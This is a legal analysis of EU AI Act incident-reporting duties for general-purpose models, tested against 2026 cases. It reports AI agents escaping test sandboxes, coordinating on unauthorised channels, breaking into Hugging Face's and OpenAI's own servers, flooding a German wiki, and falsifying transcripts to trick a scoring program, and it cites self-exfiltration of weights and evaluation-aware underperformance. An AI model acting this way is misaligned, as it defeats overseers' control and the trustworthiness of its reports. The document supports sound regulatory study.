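The Commission seems to apply Article 73(9) more widely than its wording allows. In paragraphs 57 and 60, it reasons that because energy and water companies must report disruptions under other EU laws, AI systems in those sectors are subject only to point (c). But Article 73(9) applies only if the *provider* has an equivalent duty. A software company that sells a control system to a power grid often does not operate critical infrastructure itself. Under the article's wording, such a company should still report all four kinds of harm, because the duty under the other law falls on its customer.

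AFME would exempt even incidents under point (c) from reporting where the GDPR already applies. It argued that most incidents affecting fundamental rights also involve personal data, so companies would report them twice. The concern is reasonable, but guidance cannot grant that exemption, because Article 73(9) expressly preserves reports under point (c) and only lawmakers can change that article.

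## Does the duty reach a general-purpose model, including one still being tested?

Most of the deceptive conduct researchers have reported comes from general-purpose models, such as o3 in tests by OpenAI and METR. Article 73 covers these models only when they are part of a high-risk system. However, Article 55(1)(c) gives providers of the most capable models a separate reporting duty, which clearly applies once a model is on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about models still in testing. A new model that its developer has only ever tested is probably exempt, but fewer models fit that description than one might expect.

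### What Article 55(1)(c) requires

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

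The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now impose fines up to the same maximum as for failing to report under Article 73. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

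In the dispatch example, the company built its system on another firm's general-purpose model. Suppose that model carries systemic risk, and that a fault in it caused the death in version 3. Once the high-risk rules apply, both firms may have to report the death, the dispatch company to the national authority and the model's provider to the AI Office. Until then, only the model's provider has a duty to report.

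### The missing definition

Article 55(1)(c) refers to "serious incidents", but the definition in Article 3(49) mentions only AI *systems*, not models. A model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds, for example, a user interface. The European Commission acknowledges the gap in paragraph 50 of its draft guidance on Article 73 and refers providers to the July 2025 guidelines and the Code of Practice.

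Paragraph 4 of the draft guidance excludes incidents under Article 55. Model providers can still use the guidance's explanations of the listed harms, but some of them don't suit models well. For instance, limiting causation to intended use and foreseeable misuse excludes very little when people can use a model for almost anything.

In paragraph 103 of its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission fills the gap by applying the definition in Article 3(49) to models. It replaces "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model" and keeps the four listed harms. It also adds a category, "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which includes cyberattacks and "the (self-)exfiltration of model parameters". Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In self-exfiltration, the model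 itself copies them out of the provider's control.

Applying the four harms to models is uncontroversial. A model does nothing until someone runs it, and by then it is normally part of a system.

The cybersecurity category is harder to justify. The European Commission's reason is that such breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55(1), to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure. But a duty to protect something does not automatically include a duty to report when the protection fails. A better argument is that Article 3(49) does not define "serious incident" for models, so the term has its ordinary meaning in Article 55. Under that meaning, losing control of one of the world's most capable models is a serious incident.

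A provider could answer that lawmakers chose a term they had already defined, and that a company should not face a fine for failing to report an event the Act does not mention. The same concern about legal certainty is a reason not to read near misses into Article 3(49). The concern is weaker here because the Commission published its view before the duty began to apply, but its guidelines still cannot add to the law.

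### A model that copies its own weights

In the Commission's view, a provider must report self-exfiltration even if no further harm follows. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires this of its signatories. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by working groups under Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, commits them to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", within five days of learning that their model was involved (Commitment 9).

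The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of the weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so a model that opens its own weight files without moving them could meet the definition. Read literally, the definition also covers a model that engineers have told to organise those files, but authorised work would not normally count as a security breach. If a firewall stops the model before it reaches the files, no exfiltration has occurred.

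The Code's glossary complicates this reading, because it says that the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3. A signatory might argue that this covers "serious incident", so self-exfiltration is reportable only if it leads to one of the four listed harms. But the five-day deadline would then have almost no purpose, because each of those harms already has its own deadline. Article 3(49) also defines the term only for systems, so there is arguably no definition for models that could prevail.

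How firmly a provider is bound depends on the document:

| Document | Legal force | Self-exfiltration without further harm |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(c) | Binding law | No express rule, and doubtful if the term requires a listed harm |
| July 2025 guidelines | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | Reportable |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Voluntary, a way to demonstrate compliance | Reportable within five days |
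| Reporting template | A form that creates no duty | Follows the Code |

Signing the Code is voluntary but has practical consequences. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Keeping to the Code is still not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information.

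The guidelines and the Code also differ on attacks that a model carries out against someone else. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally means breaches of the provider's own security. The Code's test is whether the model's involvement "(directly or indirectly) led to" the breach, which covers a model that breaks into another company's computers even if its own weights never leave the provider's servers.

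### Deadlines and the reporting form

For the four listed harms, the Code has the same outer limits as Article 73, but it resolves two of that article's difficulties. The time runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's *involvement*, so a provider that knows of a death but has no reason to connect it with its model is not yet late. The Code also uses one threshold for every kind of harm: the provider has established the causal link or suspects it "with reasonable likelihood".

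Suppose a provider discovers on 1 March that its model has copied its weights to an outside server. The provider must send an initial report by 6 March that describes, among other things, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The first update is due by 3 April, and further updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it is resolved on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June. That report must include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed.

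Under the Code, an incident is "resolved" when the provider has taken corrective measures to remedy the harm, "if possible", and to address the related systemic risks. A provider could therefore treat an incident as resolved while a copy of the model is still outside its control.

A model's provider may be the last to learn of an incident at an ambulance service or a bank that uses the model. Signatories therefore agree to check sources beyond their own data, such as media and police reports, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents. They also agree to keep records from the start, because evidence may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices an incident.

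The Commission published a reporting template for model incidents on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. It also notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but leaves open whether that assurance will hold in practice.

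### Where the Code uses "near miss"

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that covers both harmful events and near misses, in line with the safety science literature. The Code separates near misses from serious incidents, and none of its reporting deadlines applies to a near miss.

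Near misses matter mainly for the provider's own assessment of risk, at three points:

- Under Measure 2.1, the provider considers them when it lists the risks its model could pose.
- Under Measure 1.3, it must review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks, if near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses involving another company's similar model count too.
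- Under Measure 7.6, it must update its Model Report, which justifies releasing the model, if a near miss materially undermines that justification.

Commitment 9 mentions near misses only in Measure 9.2. A provider that reports a serious incident must include any connected patterns it has found, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". It has to report these data only if a serious incident has happened.

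The AI Office can still learn about a near miss indirectly. Suppose a model tries to copy its weights and a firewall stops it. The provider need not report the attempt, but if the attempt shows that the provider's safeguards are weaker than it had claimed, it must reassess the risks and update the Model Report. It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. But the provider itself judges whether its earlier justification still holds, and if it decides that it does, it need not tell the AI Office anything.

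The Code treats deception similarly. Its glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that detects it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. Such a model has not caused a serious incident, because there has been no listed harm or security breach. But the provider can no longer rely on its test results, which may be a reason to update the Model Report.

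### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system or model from the Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 clarifies that the exemption covers work on future products as well as pure science. If a model escapes from a laboratory test, its developer can therefore argue that the Act did not apply to the test and does not require a report.

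*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have made this argument about the AI agents that broke into other organisations during tests in 2026, and that the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said there is no clear consensus. He said the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, which fit poorly when an unreleased model affects real systems.

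Two definitions support the developer. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63) excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. Under Article 3(3), a company is a model's provider only if it both develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. An escape does not place a model on the market, because Article 3(10) requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the company has not supplied the escaped model to anyone.

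The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. The guidelines rely on Recitals 114 and 115, which call for measures throughout a model's lifecycle. Recital 115 also requires a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and most development happens before release.

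Article 52(1) also supports the Commission's view that the Act can apply to a model in development. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the guidelines note that a provider can learn this before training is complete. The rule would lose much of its purpose if the Act never applied until development had ended.

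These arguments show that the exemption cannot be absolute, but they do not fully rebut it. Lawmakers expressly wrote the early notification into Article 52, while Article 55 has no similar wording about incidents. A recital can help explain an article but cannot override it. The lifecycle duties can also be reconciled with the exemption, because a provider must be able to show when it releases a model that it assessed the risks during development, even if nobody could have enforced that duty earlier.

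### Models that have already left the testing stage

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model is placed on the market. It does not cover a company's test of a model that customers can already use, even if the test was meant to be secure and experimental.

The European Commission extends this point by defining "model" broadly. Under paragraph 23 of its guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as one model, before and after release. Suppose a company finishes a pre-training run in January, sells a version of the model in March and continues to train it. In June, an unreleased version breaks out of a test. On the Commission's reading, this model has been on the market since March, so the exemption ended then. If the June test had involved a model from a new pre-training run, the company could still rely on the exemption,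 even though the break-in would affect the victim in the same way.

A reporting duty that depends on which earlier models a model was derived from may miss serious events. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They find that the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

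A company can also end the exemption by using a model for its own work. According to the guidelines, a model is on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is "essential for providing a product or service" to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. This is the converse of a sentence in Recital 97, which exempts purely internal uses that do neither. The law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives the example of a financial technology company whose staff rely on a model for investment recommendations. That company has placed the model on the market, even though its clients have no access to it. A company whose staff use a model only to draft internal reports has not placed it on the market.

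Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, thinks this issue is especially important for models that help to develop other models. If an unreleased model writes and checks much of the software behind a company's chatbot, the company may find it hard to deny that the model is essential to the product. It could more easily deny this of a model that engineers only try out on old code for a week.

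*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways to bring internal use within the Act and weighs them against the exemptions for research. One relies on the rule that a company puts an AI *system* into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. If the system contains the company's own model, Recital 97 treats that model as placed on the market. In line with this, Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, reads the research exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external.

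This reading is persuasive for systems that staff in the EU use in their daily work, but it has limits. A company whose staff use the system only in California has not put it into service in the EU. The exemption in Recital 97 for purely internal processes would also mean little if every internal tool brought its model within the Act.

### Effects outside the laboratory

One could also reply to the developer that a model's break-in at another company is not "testing". The exemption protects research, and the other company never agreed to take part in any. The Court of Justice also tends to interpret exceptions narrowly.

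However, Article 2(8) exempts an activity, whatever its effects. If a prototype car breaks through the fence of a test track, the drive was still a test, although the manufacturer may be liable for the damage under other laws. Similarly, Article 2(8) requires exempt activities to comply with applicable EU law. Effects outside the test are a good reason for lawmakers to narrow the exemption, but it is harder to read such a limit into the present wording.

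The exemption's last sentence expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 regulates such tests for high-risk systems outside official test environments called regulatory sandboxes. A company might, for example, try out an unfinished dispatch system with a real ambulance service. Under Article 60(7), it must report any serious incident during the trial in accordance with Article 73, even though the system is not yet on the market.

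A laboratory accident does not fit this rule well. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, whereas a model that escapes from a simulated network was meant to stay inside it. An authority could argue that if planned and supervised tests on real systems fall outside the exemption, accidental and unsupervised ones should too. This is convincing as policy, but it would extend a rule about how companies design their tests to cover accidents during those tests.

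The developer of a new model that has only been tested therefore still has the better textual argument that it need not report, though a court could give more weight to Recital 115 when outsiders suffer harm. The case for reporting is stronger if the developer has signed the Code. In Commitment 9, signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Code expressly includes development before release. A signatory that does not report a serious incident during testing could argue that the Code only helps it demonstrate compliance with Article 55 and cannot extend that article. It would still have broken its commitment, and the AI Office would have reason to examine its other reports more closely.

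## How have authorities treated AI agents that acted on their own in 2026?

By 6 December 2026, no authority had decided whether any of that year's cases was a serious incident under the AI Act. The cases involve AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, filled a German wiki with messages and made contested use of a software registry called RubyGems. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the AI Office, which has since asked both companies for information but has not opened formal proceedings.

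### Hugging Face: what the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained "limited private data" and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

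OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of them had unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their answers. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions.

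On either account, the agents were pursuing a goal. Their conduct counts as an incident or malfunctioning even though OpenAI had told the models to break into software, because the targets it had set were test programs, not another company's servers. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

The but-for test is hard to apply to so many agents. If any one of the 700 had dropped out, the break-in would probably have happened anyway, so under the test hardly any single agent caused it. It makes more sense to treat the agents' joint conduct as one incident, as with the many small delays in the dispatch example.

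### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company established that its own agents were responsible. It informed Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. It had notified the AI Office by late August. Under the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, a report was due by 25 July.

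An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents messaging each other and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. The May discovery doesn't bring the deadline forward, because nothing had yet happened to Hugging Face. The Code would treat it as a near miss at most.

It is less clear that one of the four listed harms occurred:

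- **Health.** Nobody was hurt.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Even if a platform for sharing AI models belongs in this category, nothing suggests an irreversible disruption.
- **Fundamental rights.** If the private data included personal data, someone may have infringed the GDPR. That could be Hugging Face, if its security was inadequate, or OpenAI, whose software read the data without permission.
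- **Property.** The agents mainly copied data. EU product liability law counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage, but only if nobody uses the data professionally.

The fundamental rights part of the definition therefore fits best, but only weakly. OpenAI does not describe the data as personal, and "limited" data would probably not meet the large-scale threshold in the Commission's draft guidance.

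Commentators disagree about whether the attack was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch think it was. Fischer and Presta (2026) call the duty to report unclear in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. They argue that the attack led to none of the four listed harms, and that the Commission guidelines adding cybersecurity breaches to the list are not binding.

Fischer and Presta are right to have doubts about the Act itself. But OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, and the takeover of dozens of another company's servers is hard to describe as anything else. OpenAI had therefore promised to report an attack like this one, even if the Act did not oblige it to. For a developer that has not signed, much more depends on whether the courts accept the Commission's guidelines.

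The exemption for testing could still remove the legal duty. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. However, agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption did not cover its part in the attack.

Public debate has concentrated on the breach at Hugging Face, but a second breach fits the Commission's guidelines better, because they most naturally cover a takeover of the developer's own computers. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

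### Records that the agents falsified

The agents also tampered with the records of their own work, so this case is the closest real parallel to the false log in the dispatch example. They expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for how they had found an answer. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, or about 90 transcripts if the percentage applies to their whole set of around 1,300.

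The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make this check. The falsifications caused none of the listed harms, so on their own they would not have been reportable. In this respect they resemble version 1 of the dispatch example, in which the log was false but no call was delayed.

The false transcripts may still have to appear in a report about the break-in, because the Code requires a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs. They also make that analysis harder, since investigators rely on transcripts to work out what happened. The AI Office could therefore learn of deceptive conduct because it accompanied a breach, but the provider would not have to report the same conduct if there were no breach.

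The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later takeover of the research cluster. Each of the roughly 1,000 transcripts was extremely long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they mention in the text.

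### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in a decade, as an improvised message board. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts there and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

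Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had at least told the AI Office about the wiki. On 8 September, Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about it. The article cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who had said the day before that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that the Commission was examining this one. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki.

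Euractiv is probably right. It links its statement to its own earlier article on the Commission's "tick-box" warning, so both accounts seem to go back to the same remarks. Euractiv was also in direct contact with the Commission and wrote later, when there had been time to correct a misunderstanding. Hennis, who writes for the consultancy Future Prep, may have taken comments about the Hugging Face report to refer to the wiki. This would explain why, as the same article points out, the Commission named neither the date of the supposed wiki report nor the provision that required it. Some doubt remains because the Act does not create a public register of incident reports.

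If OpenAI did not report the wiki episode, it had good legal grounds. Hennis found none of the four listed harms clearly present. Harm to property comes closest, but the researchers could reconstruct deleted pages from the edit history, so the agents do not seem to have destroyed much. The Commission's test for property damage, 5% of the purchase price, also does not work for a site that nobody bought.

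The Code does not clearly help either. If the wiki allowed anyone to edit it, the agents did not need to breach its security to make 17,000 unwelcome posts. The episode could count as a near miss if it showed that the agents could coordinate in ways that might have led to something worse.

Hennis suggests that a provider may report an event like this anyway, because signatories to the Code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither a voluntary report nor OpenAI's silence can determine whether the wiki was a serious incident, and the Commission has not publicly decided whether it was.

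### RubyGems

The RubyGems case depends mainly on disputed facts. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered weakness. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

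A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not submitted a formal incident report. The spokesperson did not say that OpenAI had broken the law. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

If OpenAI's account is right, it had nothing to report, because downloading public information from a public registry harms nobody. If the researchers' account is right, a failed attempt would be a near miss, which OpenAI would not have to report, but a successful one could be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, depending on what the agents gained access to.

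OpenAI reported the case with a confirmed break-in and apparently did not report the two without one. Euractiv infers from these cases that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty rather narrowly. That is possible, but a company that applied the Code correctly would also be expected to report this way. A confirmed but minor breach would be a better test of OpenAI's approach.

### Anthropic and the three organisations

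By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials responded to both companies' incidents on 31 July by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

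Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which is different from filing a serious incident report. The Commission does not appear to have said whether Anthropic filed one. Anthropic has also published its own account of what happened.

This case resembles the Hugging Face attack more than the wiki case, because unauthorised access is a breach of security. Anthropic has also signed the Code, so it would have had to report the breach within five days if it was serious. That depends on what the model could read or change at each organisation, and for how long. Three brief logins to empty test accounts would be unlikely to qualify, but access to one customer database might.

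*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the two companies' incidents had affected organisations based in the EU. Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty to harm inside the EU. Location still matters for fundamental rights, because point (c) of the definition applies only when an obligation under Union law is infringed. An American company with no European users or customers has few such obligations, so a break-in there would be less likely to lead to an infringement.

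### The cases under the Act, the guidelines and the Code

The answers vary with the text that one applies. The following readings assume that the exemption for testing does not apply:

| Event | Four harms in Article 3(49) | July 2025 guidelines | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful, unless personal data were involved | Arguable | Reportable |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | Not on the known facts | Reportable | Reportable |
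| Posts on the German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | At most a near miss |
| RubyGems, on OpenAI's account | No | No | No |
| RubyGems, if an attempted attack failed | No | Probably not | Near miss |
| Access to three organisations by Anthropic's model | Depends on the data | Arguable | Reportable if the breach was serious |

None of these events clearly led to a listed harm. Whether a provider had to report depends almost entirely on whether cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. The agents' deception and pursuit of unapproved goals did not change the result in any row.

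### What the companies volunteered

Most public knowledge of these cases did not come from incident reports. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and independent researchers found the wiki and RubyGems cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. OpenAI could therefore have refused METR and Redwood Research access.

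Voluntary access can also influence what investigators publish. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An authority that used legal powers to obtain the same transcripts would not depend on an invitation.

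OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models taking actions that nobody intended, is also voluntary. OpenAI promised the framework after the wiki became public. On 16 September, it announced the new internal procedure, which should speed up its reporting, and disclosed further cases. Such a framework can reveal harmless events that Article 55 does not cover, but it cannot determine what the Act requires, and OpenAI can change it without asking the AI Office.

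Fischer and Presta describe two cases outside the EU that show how long a company may take to disclose an incident when it chooses the timing. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

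The EU allows an incomplete first report, which would solve the problem that OpenAI described in Australia, but only for events that qualify as serious incidents.

Authorities in California reached a clearer result than those in Brussels. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports. Fischer and Presta doubt that any AI breakout so far has clearly met that threshold. California's law mentions models that deceive their developers, but that alone did not make this attack reportable.

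### What the AI Office has done

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading AI developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

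The Commission's public tone sharpened in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing the Commission's powers, and it has not ordered any of these measures in the four cases.

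In October it emerged that the EU AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin reported that the security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

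The Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some coverage overstates this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating the two companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office "opened an investigation". A company can be fined for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information, but the Commission can send one without first concluding that anyone has broken the law.

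In November the Commission asked for more information. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that it did not believe the incident reports gave a complete picture.

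In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society organisations call on the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about themselves. The four cases support giving the EU this ability, since outsiders found the wiki posts and the activity on RubyGems.

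Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

An investigation on that basis would concern the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not the duty to report. The Commission could find that a company had breached the first duty without deciding what counts as a "serious incident". It would have to interpret that term only if it accused a company of reporting too late, too little or not at all.

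The incidents happened before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, so a company could also object to being fined for conduct that had ended by then, even though the duties already applied. The objection would be weaker if the company still had inadequate safeguards after 2 August or still owed the AI Office a report. A fined company could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which could then review the Commission's interpretation of Article 55.

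## If the incident duty does not apply, must an authority still be told?

Several duties in the AI Act and other EU laws depend on risk, or on a breach of security, and can apply even if nobody has been harmed. In version 1 of the dispatch example, an audit finds false log entries but no delayed calls. If those entries hide dangerous errors, the company that sells the system will probably have to tell the authority once Article 20(2) applies to it, in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a report is unlikely to be due unless the system also tampered with records it had already stored.

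### When a system "presents a risk"

The duty in Article 20(2) begins when a provider becomes aware that its high-risk system "presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1)". The provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority and any certification body that issued a certificate for the system. The provider does not first have to find a causal link to an injury. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows the same wording after the July 2026 amendments.

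Article 79(1) takes its definition from general product law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A product presents a risk if it has "the potential to affect adversely" people's health, safety or certain other interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The regulation has a separate category of "serious risk" for products that require rapid intervention, but Article 79(1) does not refer to it, so an ordinary risk is enough.

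A false log clearly has the potential to affect health, because the supervisor uses it to find wrong rankings. Whether the risk is unacceptable depends on which entries are false. Suppose the system makes 250 wrong rankings in 10,000 calls, and the supervisor corrects 80% of those that the log shows honestly:

- With an honest log, 50 wrong rankings remain uncorrected.
- If 200 false entries each hide a wrong ranking, the supervisor can correct only 40 of the other 50, and 210 remain.
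- If 210 false entries are spread at random, they hide only about five wrong rankings, and about 54 remain.

A system that hides 200 of its errors presents a risk on almost any view, even if no patient has been harmed yet. Random false entries increase the risk so little that Article 20(2) may not apply. Article 20(1) would still require the provider to repair a log that does not comply with the Act and to inform its customers, but not to tell an authority.

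The company told ambulance services to check the rankings through the log, and an error rate that is acceptable with that check working may be too high without it. The company might object that 210 uncorrected errors are still fewer than human call-takers would make, which would be a good argument if it had sold the system to work without supervision.

It might also argue that Article 20(2) covers only systems that break the Act's rules, because the provider must describe "the nature of the non-compliance". Article 82 weakens this argument, since under it a system can comply with the Act and still present a risk. The argument hardly matters in version 1, because a log that doesn't show most of the errors probably breaches the rules on logging or human oversight.

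Fixing the fault quickly should not remove the duty to inform the authority either. The provider must also report "any relevant corrective action taken", which suggests lawmakers expected some providers to fix the fault before reporting it.

Article 20(2) is narrower than the incident duty in one respect, because Article 79(1) covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a fault could damage only goods in an unstaffed warehouse, the provider need not warn anyone under Article 20(2), but it would have to report serious damage once it occurred.

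An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order corrective action within 15 working days, or within any shorter period set by the relevant product law. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting the system or withdrawing it from the national market. For a high-risk system that complies but still presents a risk, Article 82 lets the authority set the deadline.

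### The deployer must warn and stop

A deployer has to act on weaker evidence than a provider. Under Article 26(5), it needs only "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions "may result in" a risk of this kind. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use of the system. A later sentence in the same paragraph sets out a separate duty that applies only to serious incidents, and Hennis's statement that the deployer's duty "only fires on a serious incident" is true only of that duty.

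If the ambulance service commissioned the audit in version 1, it would therefore itself have to warn the authority when the false entries hide dangerous rankings. Its warning would also make the company aware of the risk, which would start the company's duty under Article 20(2). Lawmakers evidently expected this sequence, because they require the provider to investigate with "the reporting deployer" where there is one.

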